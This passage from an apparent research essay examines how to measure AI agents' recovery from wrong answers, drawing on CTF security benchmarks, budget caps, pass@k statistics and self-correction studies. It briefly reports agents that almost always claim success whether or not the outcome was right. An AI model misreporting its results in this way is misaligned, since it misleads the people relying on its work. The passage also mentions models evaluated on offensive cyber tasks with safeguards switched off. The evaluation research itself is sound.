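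*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k runs per task. The average value of any estimate based on n runs is a polynomial of degree at most n in the task's success rate p, while pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, so fewer than k runs can't match it for every p. With exactly k runs, the estimate is noisy because it can only be 0 or 1 for each task. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends between 2k and 4k runs, or 6 to 12 for pass@3. For a task with a 20% success rate, going from 3 runs to 10 halves the standard error of pass@3, from 50 percentage points to 25. Averaged over 40 such tasks, the error falls from about 8 points to 4.

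How to calculate the margin of error also depends on whether the conclusions are meant to apply beyond the challenges tested. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) resamples only the runs within each task, which suits a comparison of agents on one fixed set of challenges. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which uses 20 runs per task, resamples whole tasks and keeps all the runs of each. This is better for drawing conclusions about challenges outside the benchmark.

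Deciding whether an agent should continue or restart on one task takes far more data. Jain and Vedam tested 103 such decisions with five runs per task and could not settle any of them with their cautious statistical method. Even for a single decision, that method would need 42 failures in a row to show that a success rate is below 10%. Most evaluators can more realistically compare the two options within each task and then average the differences over many tasks.

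### One long run or ten short ones

A higher pass@k doesn't by itself make restarting the better choice, because k full runs can use up to k times as many turns as one. Turtayev and colleagues' ten runs had 100 turns in total, while the single run had ten, and they did not test one run of 100 turns.

Researchers at UK AISI made the comparison at equal total budgets in June 2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared one long run with two, five or ten shorter runs that split the same number of tokens. An agent could submit many answers within a run, so a long run gave it more room to recover from a wrong one. These are the averages for one run and for ten at the largest budgets:

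| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Gain (points) | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
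| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |

Splitting the token budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers a question. On the other three, the model uses tools and builds on its earlier work, and ten short runs overtook one long run only near the top of the budget range. Below that point, each short run had too few tokens to make progress.

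Both approaches had the same token limit, but the models may not have used the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. When models got no feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench. A single long run could therefore stop with most of its tokens unused, while splitting the budget into ten runs gave the model nine more chances. Some of the gain may come from that difference. The estimates for ten runs also rest on at most ten runs per task, the minimum needed to make them.

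Newer models tended to gain less from splitting their budget on all five benchmarks. The rank correlation between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro to −0.73 on TerminalBench, where −1 would mean that each newer model gained less than every older one. With six models, this is only a rough trend, and it may be partly because better models have less room to improve. But that can't explain why some new models did worse when their budget was split. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer FrontierMath problems in ten short runs than in one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if these models couldn't make use of a long run after an early failure.

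Studies in other fields also find that whether to continue or start again depends on how long a run needs to produce good results. *SEAR* (2026), which has agents write programs for robots, compared one 60-minute session with the best of three 20-minute sessions. The long session did better when an agent typically needed more than 20 minutes for its first success. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), extending runs from six hours to twelve raised the average score on one machine-learning task only from 52.0 to 52.7. Spending the same hours on additional six-hour runs and keeping the best result worked better.

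McFadyen and colleagues left their cyber tasks, 71 CTF challenges and a simulated network attack, out of the splitting comparison. The results for these tasks came from earlier evaluations with a slightly different set-up, so the team used them only to study how scores rise with larger budgets. TerminalBench is probably the nearest substitute, since its agents also work at a command line and build on what they have already done. If CTF agents behave similarly, splitting a small budget would hurt them. Shanghai AI Lab's limit of about 15 rounds would have given two fresh runs only seven or eight rounds each.

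## Set the limits on a run

Shanghai AI Lab's limit of about 15 turns left agents few turns to recover from a wrong flag. Stopping a run early usually prevents more recoveries than direct solves, because to recover, an agent has to make a mistake, notice it, and redo some of the work. If the limit is tight enough, almost any agent will seem to succeed on the first try or not at all.

### Turns, tokens, time and money

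A cap on turns is the easiest limit to understand, but it counts a one-line file listing the same as a turn in which the model reasons at length and writes a long script. This gives an advantage to agents that do more in each turn.

A cap on tokens limits how much text the model reads and writes. The model normally rereads its memory at every turn, so each turn uses more tokens than the last. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the memory. Turn 10 then uses about 20,000 tokens, turn 50 uses about 100,000, and the first 50 turns use about 2.5 million in total. Doubling the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million allows only 20 more turns. A failed attempt uses tokens when the agent makes it and again on each later turn that rereads it.

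Real runs show the same growth. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro use up to 16 million tokens, or an average of up to 64,000 per turn. *Context compaction* slows this growth by replacing the older part of a run with a summary. But the summary may leave out a failed idea, and the agent may then try it again.

How much an agent can do under a time cap also depends on how quickly the provider's servers respond and how long each command takes to run, neither of which has much to do with the agent's ability.

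How much an agent can do under a spending cap depends on the model's price, and prices vary widely. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two models on short security tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, a $5 cap would end a typical Opus run before it solved the task, but would let the DeepSeek agent solve it many times.

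### Reading a cumulative success curve

A *cumulative success curve* shows what share of runs have succeeded by each point in the budget. McFadyen and colleagues define it in two steps. Let κᵢ be the amount of budget that run i has used when it first reaches a correct answer. Then, for tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't:

- Sᵢ(t) = 1 if run i succeeds and κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.
- S(t) = the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs.

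They measure the budget in tokens, but turns or dollars work equally well.

Suppose an agent makes ten runs at a puzzle, with a cap of 40 turns. It finds the flag at turns 4, 6, 7, 12, 18 and 31, and the other four runs fail. The logs show that the three quickest solves involved no serious error, while the other three came after a wrong line of attack. The table shows what an evaluator would have seen under different caps. (The last two columns are for the discussion of cost below.)

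| Cap (turns) | Success rate | Solves | Solves after an error | Turns used by all runs | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1 | 0 | 49 | 49.0 |
| 7 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 66 | 22.0 |
| 12 | 40% | 4 | 1 | 101 | 25.3 |
| 18 | 50% | 5 | 2 | 137 | 27.4 |
| 31 | 60% | 6 | 3 | 202 | 33.7 |
| 40 | 60% | 6 | 3 | 238 | 39.7 |

With a cap of 7 turns, the agent solves the puzzle in three runs, all without making an error first, so an evaluator might conclude that it can't recover from errors. With a cap of 40 turns, half of its solves come after an error.

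One set of long runs is enough to fill in every row, because the evaluator can count the runs that had succeeded by turn 7 or turn 12. This only works if the agent doesn't know its limit, since an agent that knows it has seven turns may hurry or submit a guess. Kassianik and colleagues used this method on *Cybench* and did not tell the agents their cost or token budgets.

The right-hand end of the curve shows whether a higher cap would have changed the score. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope there as:

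g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, judged from the last doubling. They call growth weak if g is below 1. In the toy example, success rises from 50% at turn 20 to 60% at turn 40, so g is about 33. By this measure the curve is still rising steeply, even though no run succeeded after turn 31. (With ten runs, of course, a single late solve makes all the difference.)

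A curve may be flat because the agents kept working without success, or because the runs had already ended when the agents gave up or used all their submissions. In the second case, raising the cap would not change the curve, but allowing more submissions might. Evaluators should therefore record why each run stopped, as Shanghai AI Lab partly did with its colour-coded chart.

### Fifty million tokens

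UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) tested much larger budgets in collaboration with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private security tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI used context compaction so agents could keep working after their memory filled up, and Irregular used a similar method.

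Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million, already a large budget, would have recorded those tasks as ones the models could not solve.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

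Older models gained less from the extra budget. According to UK AISI, many earlier models plateaued quickly because they struggled to recover from failures, keep track of the state of a run, and plan far ahead. This gives some support to Shanghai AI Lab's conclusion, since the lab tested models from before July 2025. But UK AISI did not measure the three weaknesses separately. An agent that forgets what it has tried will look much like one that can't correct a mistake, and better compaction might help only the first. UK AISI also could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffold.

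The later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues covers ten models on 71 of UK AISI's CTF tasks, and by their measure all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. One of them was OpenAI's o3, released in the same month as o4-mini, which was one of the best models in the Shanghai test. But the threshold for "still improving" is very low. With five runs per task, a model passes it if just two of its 355 runs first succeed between 25 million and 50 million tokens. The result shows that o3 had not completely stopped improving, but it is little evidence that models of that generation make good use of long runs.

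On the CTF tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more of the hard tasks, succeeded more consistently across repeated runs, and used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. So newer models did not improve only by working longer. A small budget can therefore show some of the progress between generations, but it misses the harder tasks that newer models solve late in a run.

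### Long tasks also produce late solves

An agent that solves a challenge late in a run has not necessarily recovered from a mistake, because longer tasks take more tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the follow-up to the March study, takes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks, and compares its token use with the time a skilled human would need. In both sets, token use rose with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task takes millions.

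Even an agent that makes no mistakes will solve an eight-hour task late in its token budget. Some of the 8% of tasks that needed more than 10 million tokens probably needed that many only because they were long.

Comparing runs on the same task helps separate the two explanations. If an agent solved a task with 3 million tokens in one run and 30 million in another, detours probably account for much of the difference, and the log of the longer run is a good place to look for recovery. If every successful run took about 30 million, the task more likely requires that many. This comparison needs several successes per task, which is another reason to repeat runs even when each one is expensive.

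The same relationship means that a fixed cap affects the longest tasks first. UK AISI summarises a model's ability by its *80% time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that it would complete 80% of the time. For the best models, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Progress also looked faster at the higher budget, where the fitted trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper.

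### Cost per success

Higher caps cost more, and at some point the extra tokens go mostly to runs that will never succeed. Irregular proposed a simple way to find that point, the *cost per success*:

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successes

The cost per success includes failed runs. With a very low cap, almost no runs succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the cap rises and more runs succeed, then climbs again when most of the remaining runs are stuck. UK AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks, and AISI recommends looking for the lowest point to estimate capability without overspending.

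Total cost depends more on the number of tasks and repeats than on the price of any one run. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs averaged less than $1 on easy tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few tasks approached $100. At $10 per run, ten runs on each of 40 tasks would cost $4,000.

The cap with the fewest turns per success is a poor choice for studying recovery, however. In the toy example, that cap is 7 turns, with an average of 22 turns per success, and it hides all three recoveries. This is likely to happen with real agents too. The average falls as long as the next success adds fewer turns than the average so far, and rises once it adds more. Successes that follow an error tend to come late, so many of them will fall beyond the cap where the average is lowest.

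Kassianik and colleagues' runs with DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open model, show the trade-off with real money. They allowed up to $2.10 per run and then worked out what would have happened with a cap of $0.80. Under the lower cap, the 117 runs would have cost $30.43 and solved the challenge 89 times, or $0.34 per success. The higher cap added 12 successes for another $18.45, about $1.54 each, and raised the average to $0.48. (The paper prints figures three times as high, apparently because it divides the cost of all three runs per challenge by the number solved in an average single pass.)

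The $0.80 cap yields more flags for a fixed sum than the $2.10 cap. But an evaluator studying whether the agent recovers would want the 12 extra successes from the higher cap, and would probably read those logs first. For that purpose, the cap with the lowest cost per flag is better treated as a minimum. The evaluator can raise the cap from there until the success curve flattens or the money runs out, and report the final slope so readers know which happened.

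The lowest point is also a reasonable place to consider a restart, because after it, continuing runs costs more per success than the average up to that point. Whether restarting would help still depends on each task's restart baseline.

### Cybench in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the best score in Shanghai AI Lab's test was 25%. By July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues had measured 94.1% for GPT-5.5 and 86.4% for DeepSeek v4 Flash on nearly the same challenges, though the two models reached their scores in very different ways.

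GPT-5.5 averaged about 21 tool calls per run, where a tool call is one command or script. Capping its runs at $0.80 instead of the full budget would have lowered its score by only 2.6 points. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged about 145 calls, and the same cap would have lowered its score by about ten points, to 76.1%. Most models in the study gained little after about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after more than 800.

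The obvious interpretation is that GPT-5.5 solves challenges directly while DeepSeek v4 Flash works by trial and error. Kassianik and colleagues lean toward this view and suggest that a larger budget on *Cybench* typically lets agents explore more and gives them more chances to recover from false starts. If so, DeepSeek v4 Flash is a counterexample to the idea that agents succeed early or not at all, and a 15-turn limit would have hidden most of what makes it successful.

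Tool calls are only a rough guide to this. One agent may write a long script in a single call while another takes ten small steps toward the same result, without either making an error. GPT-5.5 may also correct itself in its written reasoning before it issues a command. And the averages include failed runs, which can be very long. If DeepSeek v4 Flash's 16 failed runs had used 500 calls each, they would account for almost half of its average.

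Several things changed between the two tests besides the models:

| | Shanghai AI Lab | Kassianik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 25% (DeepSeek-R1) | 94.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Challenges | 40 | 39 |
| Runs per challenge | one | three, averaged |
| Submissions per run | up to three | up to three |
| Limit per run | 30 messages, about 15 turns | $2.10 of model use |
| Memory in long runs | memory module | automatic compaction |

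The limit matters most for the question of recovery. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 calls, more than the 2025 limit allowed unless it often made several calls in one turn. But a few long runs could have raised that average, so many of its solves may still have fit within the limit's 15 turns. Better models probably explain most of the improvement for GPT-5.5, while the larger budget probably explains more of it for DeepSeek v4 Flash. Running DeepSeek-R1 with a $2.10 budget and GPT-5.5 with 30 messages would largely settle this, and neither would cost much.

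Memorisation is harder to rule out. Models trained later have had more opportunity to learn the published solutions, and a model that remembered a solution would need few calls and little money, as GPT-5.5 did. Kassianik and colleagues tested for memorisation only on their other benchmark, BOTS v1, a public set of questions about recorded attacks on company networks. Given only the question and no tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13.1%. This is a good reason to run the same check on *Cybench*, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 had memorised any flags there.

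Refusals also distort the scores. GPT-5.5 failed 7 of its 117 runs, and Kassianik and colleagues classify 7 runs as refusals, so it appears to have solved the challenge every time it did not refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and solved the other 11, so it scored only 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the same model scored 87.2%. Refusals are unrelated to an agent's ability to correct its mistakes, so evaluators who study recovery should exclude those runs.

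### Which suites still leave room for failure

*Cybench* is now saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished by their scores. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 100% in single runs on 35 of the challenges. According to the notes, Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the strongest models.

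UK AISI's suite of short tasks has reached a similar point, at least for measuring time horizons. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, in every run. GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every run, and did the same on the sixth once UK AISI removed the cap, so its earlier failures on that task were due to the token limit. UK AISI keeps the cap because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon, and because a constant limit allows comparisons with older models.

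The hardest tasks are not always the longest, and models still struggled with some of the suite in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Cheaper models also have room to improve. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, the best open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

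Developers have moved to harder tests. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it found that no public benchmark for writing exploits was difficult enough for the model, and it has since used two newer ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on both than Claude Opus 5, so the benchmarks could still separate its models. The newest official evaluation, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, uses a simulated network instead of short tasks. Both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off.

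Saturation makes recovery harder to study, because an agent that solves every task quickly makes few errors to recover from. Lowering the cap would produce more failures, but mostly by stopping runs that would have succeeded, and late recoveries would be among the first to be cut off. For current models, it makes more sense to keep the cap high and choose harder tasks, ideally new ones with no published solutions.

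## Decide what the agent is told after a wrong answer

An agent can't correct a wrong flag unless it finds out that the flag is wrong. Shanghai AI Lab's agents probably had help finding out. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's standard agent scores each submission and lets the run continue only if the answer was incorrect. An agent that still has turns after submitting can therefore infer that it failed, whatever the message says. If the lab's agent worked the same way, the lab measured how agents respond when they learn only that an answer is wrong, not whether they notice their own mistakes.

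### Own judgement, environment signals and verdicts

When a model relies on its *own judgement*, it reviews its work without any new information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. The agent in the toy puzzle would have done this if it had reread its plan and dropped the poem before running a script.

*Environment signals* come from the computer the agent is working on. The misspelt file name produced an error message, which is hard to miss. The ten letters that spelled nothing were a weaker signal, because the script had run without an error. A known flag format is also a signal, because an agent that expects flag{...} has reason to doubt iodj{soxp}. The prompt for Inspect's example CTF agent states the format.

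A *grader's verdict*, or oracle feedback, is a truthful report of whether the agent's submission was correct. It doesn't show whether the mistake was a single character or the whole approach.

Environment signals reveal some mistakes much better than others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested agents that operate business software by writing code. Wrong field names and malformed requests produced errors the agents could act on, but poor business decisions and breaches of company policy produced none. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not the outcome was right. A CTF agent is in much the same position when its script works but its idea is wrong.

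Agents can get feedback by writing their own tests, but those tests reflect the agent's misunderstandings. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to a program in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it also passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among stages where the agent's tests passed in some runs and failed in others, the hidden pass rate was 52.9% after a pass and 47.9% after a failure, so the agent's tests barely predicted the hidden result.

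Agents also sometimes ignore a clear signal. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed coding requests. In at least 43 of them, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in grading, and the agent submitted without ever reporting it fixed. More often, the agent had no warning. In a wider count across ten models, 59% of failures followed a clean local test run.

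### Unaided correction in 2023 and 2024

Early work on self-correction often mixed the model's own judgement with the grader's verdict. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, separated them. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In one condition, the correct answer determined when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. These are the accuracies, with up to two rounds of review:

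| Model and test | First answer | With oracle | Without oracle, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every score rose with the oracle and fell when the models reviewed their answers unaided. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

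A short calculation shows why this is so damaging. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

The review helps only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy before the review, f is the rate at which it fixes wrong answers, and b is the rate at which it breaks right ones. A model that is right half the time has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. At 90% accuracy, f has to be more than nine times b, and at GPT-4's 95.5%, more than 21 times. If an oracle stops the run at a correct answer, b is zero and the score cannot fall.

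Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback, such as the results of running code, or when developers had trained the model for it on a large scale. They also found that some studies had started from needlessly weak first answers, which made later improvements look larger.

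Kamoi and colleagues call experiments with oracle feedback unrealistic, because someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model. CTFs are an exception, since the competition accepts or rejects each flag. But unsupervised work usually has no such grader, so an agent's ability to recover after being told a flag is wrong may overstate how well it would do there.

### What newer models do with their own errors

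*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error in their own output less readily than the same error in someone else's. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across the main set of models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models in Shanghai AI Lab's test. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites an 89.3% reduction in the blind spot from adding the word "Wait" after the error, which suggests that the models could correct their own errors but normally did not.

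Reasoning models write "wait" without being asked, but this seldom changes their answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. They marked each candidate answer in the written reasoning and checked whether the next one differed. More than 90% of the later candidates repeated the previous answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first candidate used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

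The 90% supports Shanghai AI Lab less strongly than it appears to because, like the laboratory's 83 of 90, it includes reflections on answers that were already right, where there was nothing to correct. Kang and colleagues also count only what happens after a first candidate answer, so they miss cases where a model abandons a bad method before giving one. The more useful figure is the small gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points.

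Their training experiment suggests that practice in reflection can help mainly by improving first answers. They trained two small models on solutions containing either one candidate answer or six. The models trained on six scored about four points higher, with 3.75 of those points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. Training on examples full of checking can therefore make a model look more like one that succeeds immediately or not at all.

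By 2026, unaided review helped on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that the gains depended on how easily a model could check its answer. The gains were clearest on SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed about 73% of its wrong SAT answers and broke none of its right ones, raising its score from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model fixed about 20% of its wrong answers but broke 38% of its right ones, and its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

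CTF flags fall between the two. A string in the right format is probably the flag, especially if a target server returned it, but it could be a decoy or only part of the answer. When a challenge doesn't state its flag format, the agent has less to check its answer against.

Agents also tend to be too confident about longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that solved 22% to 35% of their coding tasks systematically overestimated their chances. In the paper's opening example, the estimated chance of success rises from 72% before any code is written to 78% midway through. An agent this confident has little reason to look for a mistake before submitting.

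### Being told "wrong"

Telling an agent that its answer is wrong means it doesn't have to notice the error itself, but it still has to find another answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten retries on questions they had answered incorrectly. Two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, were also in Shanghai AI Lab's test. In some retries, the models learned only that their answer was wrong. In others, they got an explanation from a second model that could see the correct answer and, where there was one, the full solution.

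Scores usually rose quickly over the first two to four retries and then levelled off. Explaining the error helped much more than only saying that the answer was wrong. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations and about 47% without. But even with explanations, every model stayed below the score that Jiang and colleagues calculated it could reach by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that those options were wrong, although trying each option in turn would have found the answer.

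As Shanghai AI Lab observed, 2025-generation models sometimes repeated an answer already identified as wrong. They also corrected many of their errors, which is evidence against a general inability to self-correct.

More recent work still finds that outside feedback helps, and that weaker models need it more. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of problems that a large model fixed in a set of naturalistic conversations from 70% to 89%, and the share that a small model fixed from 26% to 53%. This feedback described what was wrong, so telling the models only that they were wrong would probably have helped less.

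### Up to 999 submissions

The best evidence on resubmission by recent agents comes from McFadyen and colleagues' June 2026 study, which also compared one long run with several short ones. The study tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on the same five non-cyber benchmarks. Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions, with up to 999 submissions per run.

In the no-feedback condition, the agent received the reply "Your answer has been saved" after every submission, right or wrong. In the oracle condition, the agent learned whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the agent learned its score. After each submission that did not end the run, the agent received a prompt to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. As before, a run also ended after three equivalent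 answers in a row, as judged by a separate model.

Later submissions raised success on all five benchmarks. The gains below are in percentage points, measured from the first submission to the end of the run. A run counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct.

| Benchmark | Average gain | "Answer saved" | Oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (saved / oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
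| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

The "answer saved" column shows that models can improve on a first answer without being told it was wrong. Inviting them to try something different may have helped, since an agent in ordinary use would often have stopped after its first submission.

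Oracle feedback made a statistically significant difference on only two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On both, successful runs with feedback used slightly more submissions than those without it, probably because agents that knew they were wrong kept looking. Some of the large gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from guessing, since its questions have short answers and the agents made many brief attempts. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions to limit guessing.

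Their figures also allow an estimate of the late success rate, which is missing from the Shanghai report. The estimates below cover the oracle condition and leave out HealthBench because it uses partial credit.

| Benchmark | First submission correct | Correct by the end | Late success rate | Share of successes on first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 57% | 65% | 18% | 88% |
| TerminalBench | 53% | 66% | 27% | 81% |
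| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 69% | 34% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24% | 50% | 33% | 49% |

Between about one in six and one in three of the runs without a correct first submission still succeeded. (The success rates after a wrong answer may be slightly higher, because these runs include any in which the agent never submitted.) The observed rates are well above most of those consistent with the Shanghai data. They rule out the idea that current agents almost never succeed after a wrong answer, but they don't show that continuing was better than a fresh run.

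Shanghai AI Lab's limit of three submissions was probably not the main reason it saw so few late solves, because three submissions with oracle feedback achieved 90% of the gain on three of the five benchmarks. The limit of about 15 turns is a likelier cause, along with older models and harder tasks.

### How the unsolved runs ended

Most unsolved runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. This is hard to interpret in the "answer saved" condition, where resubmitting may be sensible because an agent that is confident in its answer has no other way to stop.

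That excuse doesn't apply when the agent has been told its answer is wrong. Yet with oracle feedback, about 86% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath ended because of repeated answers, as did 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench the figure was 61%, and the other unsolved runs ran out of tokens. This is the study's best support for the view of Shanghai AI Lab, which had described agents repeating a flawed process after a wrong flag. Newer models recover more often than the lab's conclusion suggests, but when they fail to recover, it is often in the way the lab described.

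Stopping these runs after three equivalent answers may slightly exaggerate the pattern, because an agent might still have changed its approach on the fourth or fifth. The model that judged equivalence may also have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

### Right answers that agents abandon

Counting a run as a success if any submission was correct hides cases where an agent without feedback submits the right answer, doubts it and replaces it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last submission, which is closer to ordinary use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot suggested that having a model choose among all the submitted answers could recover much of the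 loss on some benchmarks.

Feedback doesn't fully prevent such regressions when a task has several parts. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents three rounds, with feedback between rounds, and checked whether features that had worked before still worked. For Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate on those checks fell from 95% after the second round to 90% after the third, while GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 95% to 100%. The rates all move in steps of five points, so each change may come from a single task. Most of the improvement on the new features came in the second round, so the third had less to add and could still break working code.

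In a CTF with oracle feedback, the agent can't abandon a correct flag after submitting it, because the run ends there. This could still happen if the agent gets no verdict. To measure unaided correction, evaluators should score the last flag submitted and keep the run going after a correct answer so that the agent can't infer the verdict.

### When first-try success is a sign of competence

A strong agent can be good at correcting its wrong answers and still get most of its successes on the first submission. Suppose two agents each correct 30% of their wrong first answers. The weaker one solves 30% of tasks on the first submission and another 21% later, so 59% of its successes come on the first submission. The stronger one solves 80% on the first submission and another 6% later, so its share is 93%, close to Shanghai AI Lab's 83 of 90.

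Recent results partly fit this pattern. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to gain less from later submissions on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, which they attribute to the models getting more answers right the first time. They found essentially no trend on SWE-Bench Pro or FrontierMath, and newer models gained slightly more on HealthBench. The comparison covered six models, so none of these trends is firm. In Stav and colleagues' tests, the strongest model, Gemini Pro, also gained less than most of the others from reviewing its answers. It had fewer errors to fix, and may already have corrected some while reasoning.

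However, competence can't explain the Shanghai figure, because those agents solved only 10.7% of their runs. A high first-submission share means the agent rarely needs to recover if its overall success rate is also high, but if that rate is low, either the agent recovers poorly or most of the tasks are far beyond it.

### How far this applies to security tasks

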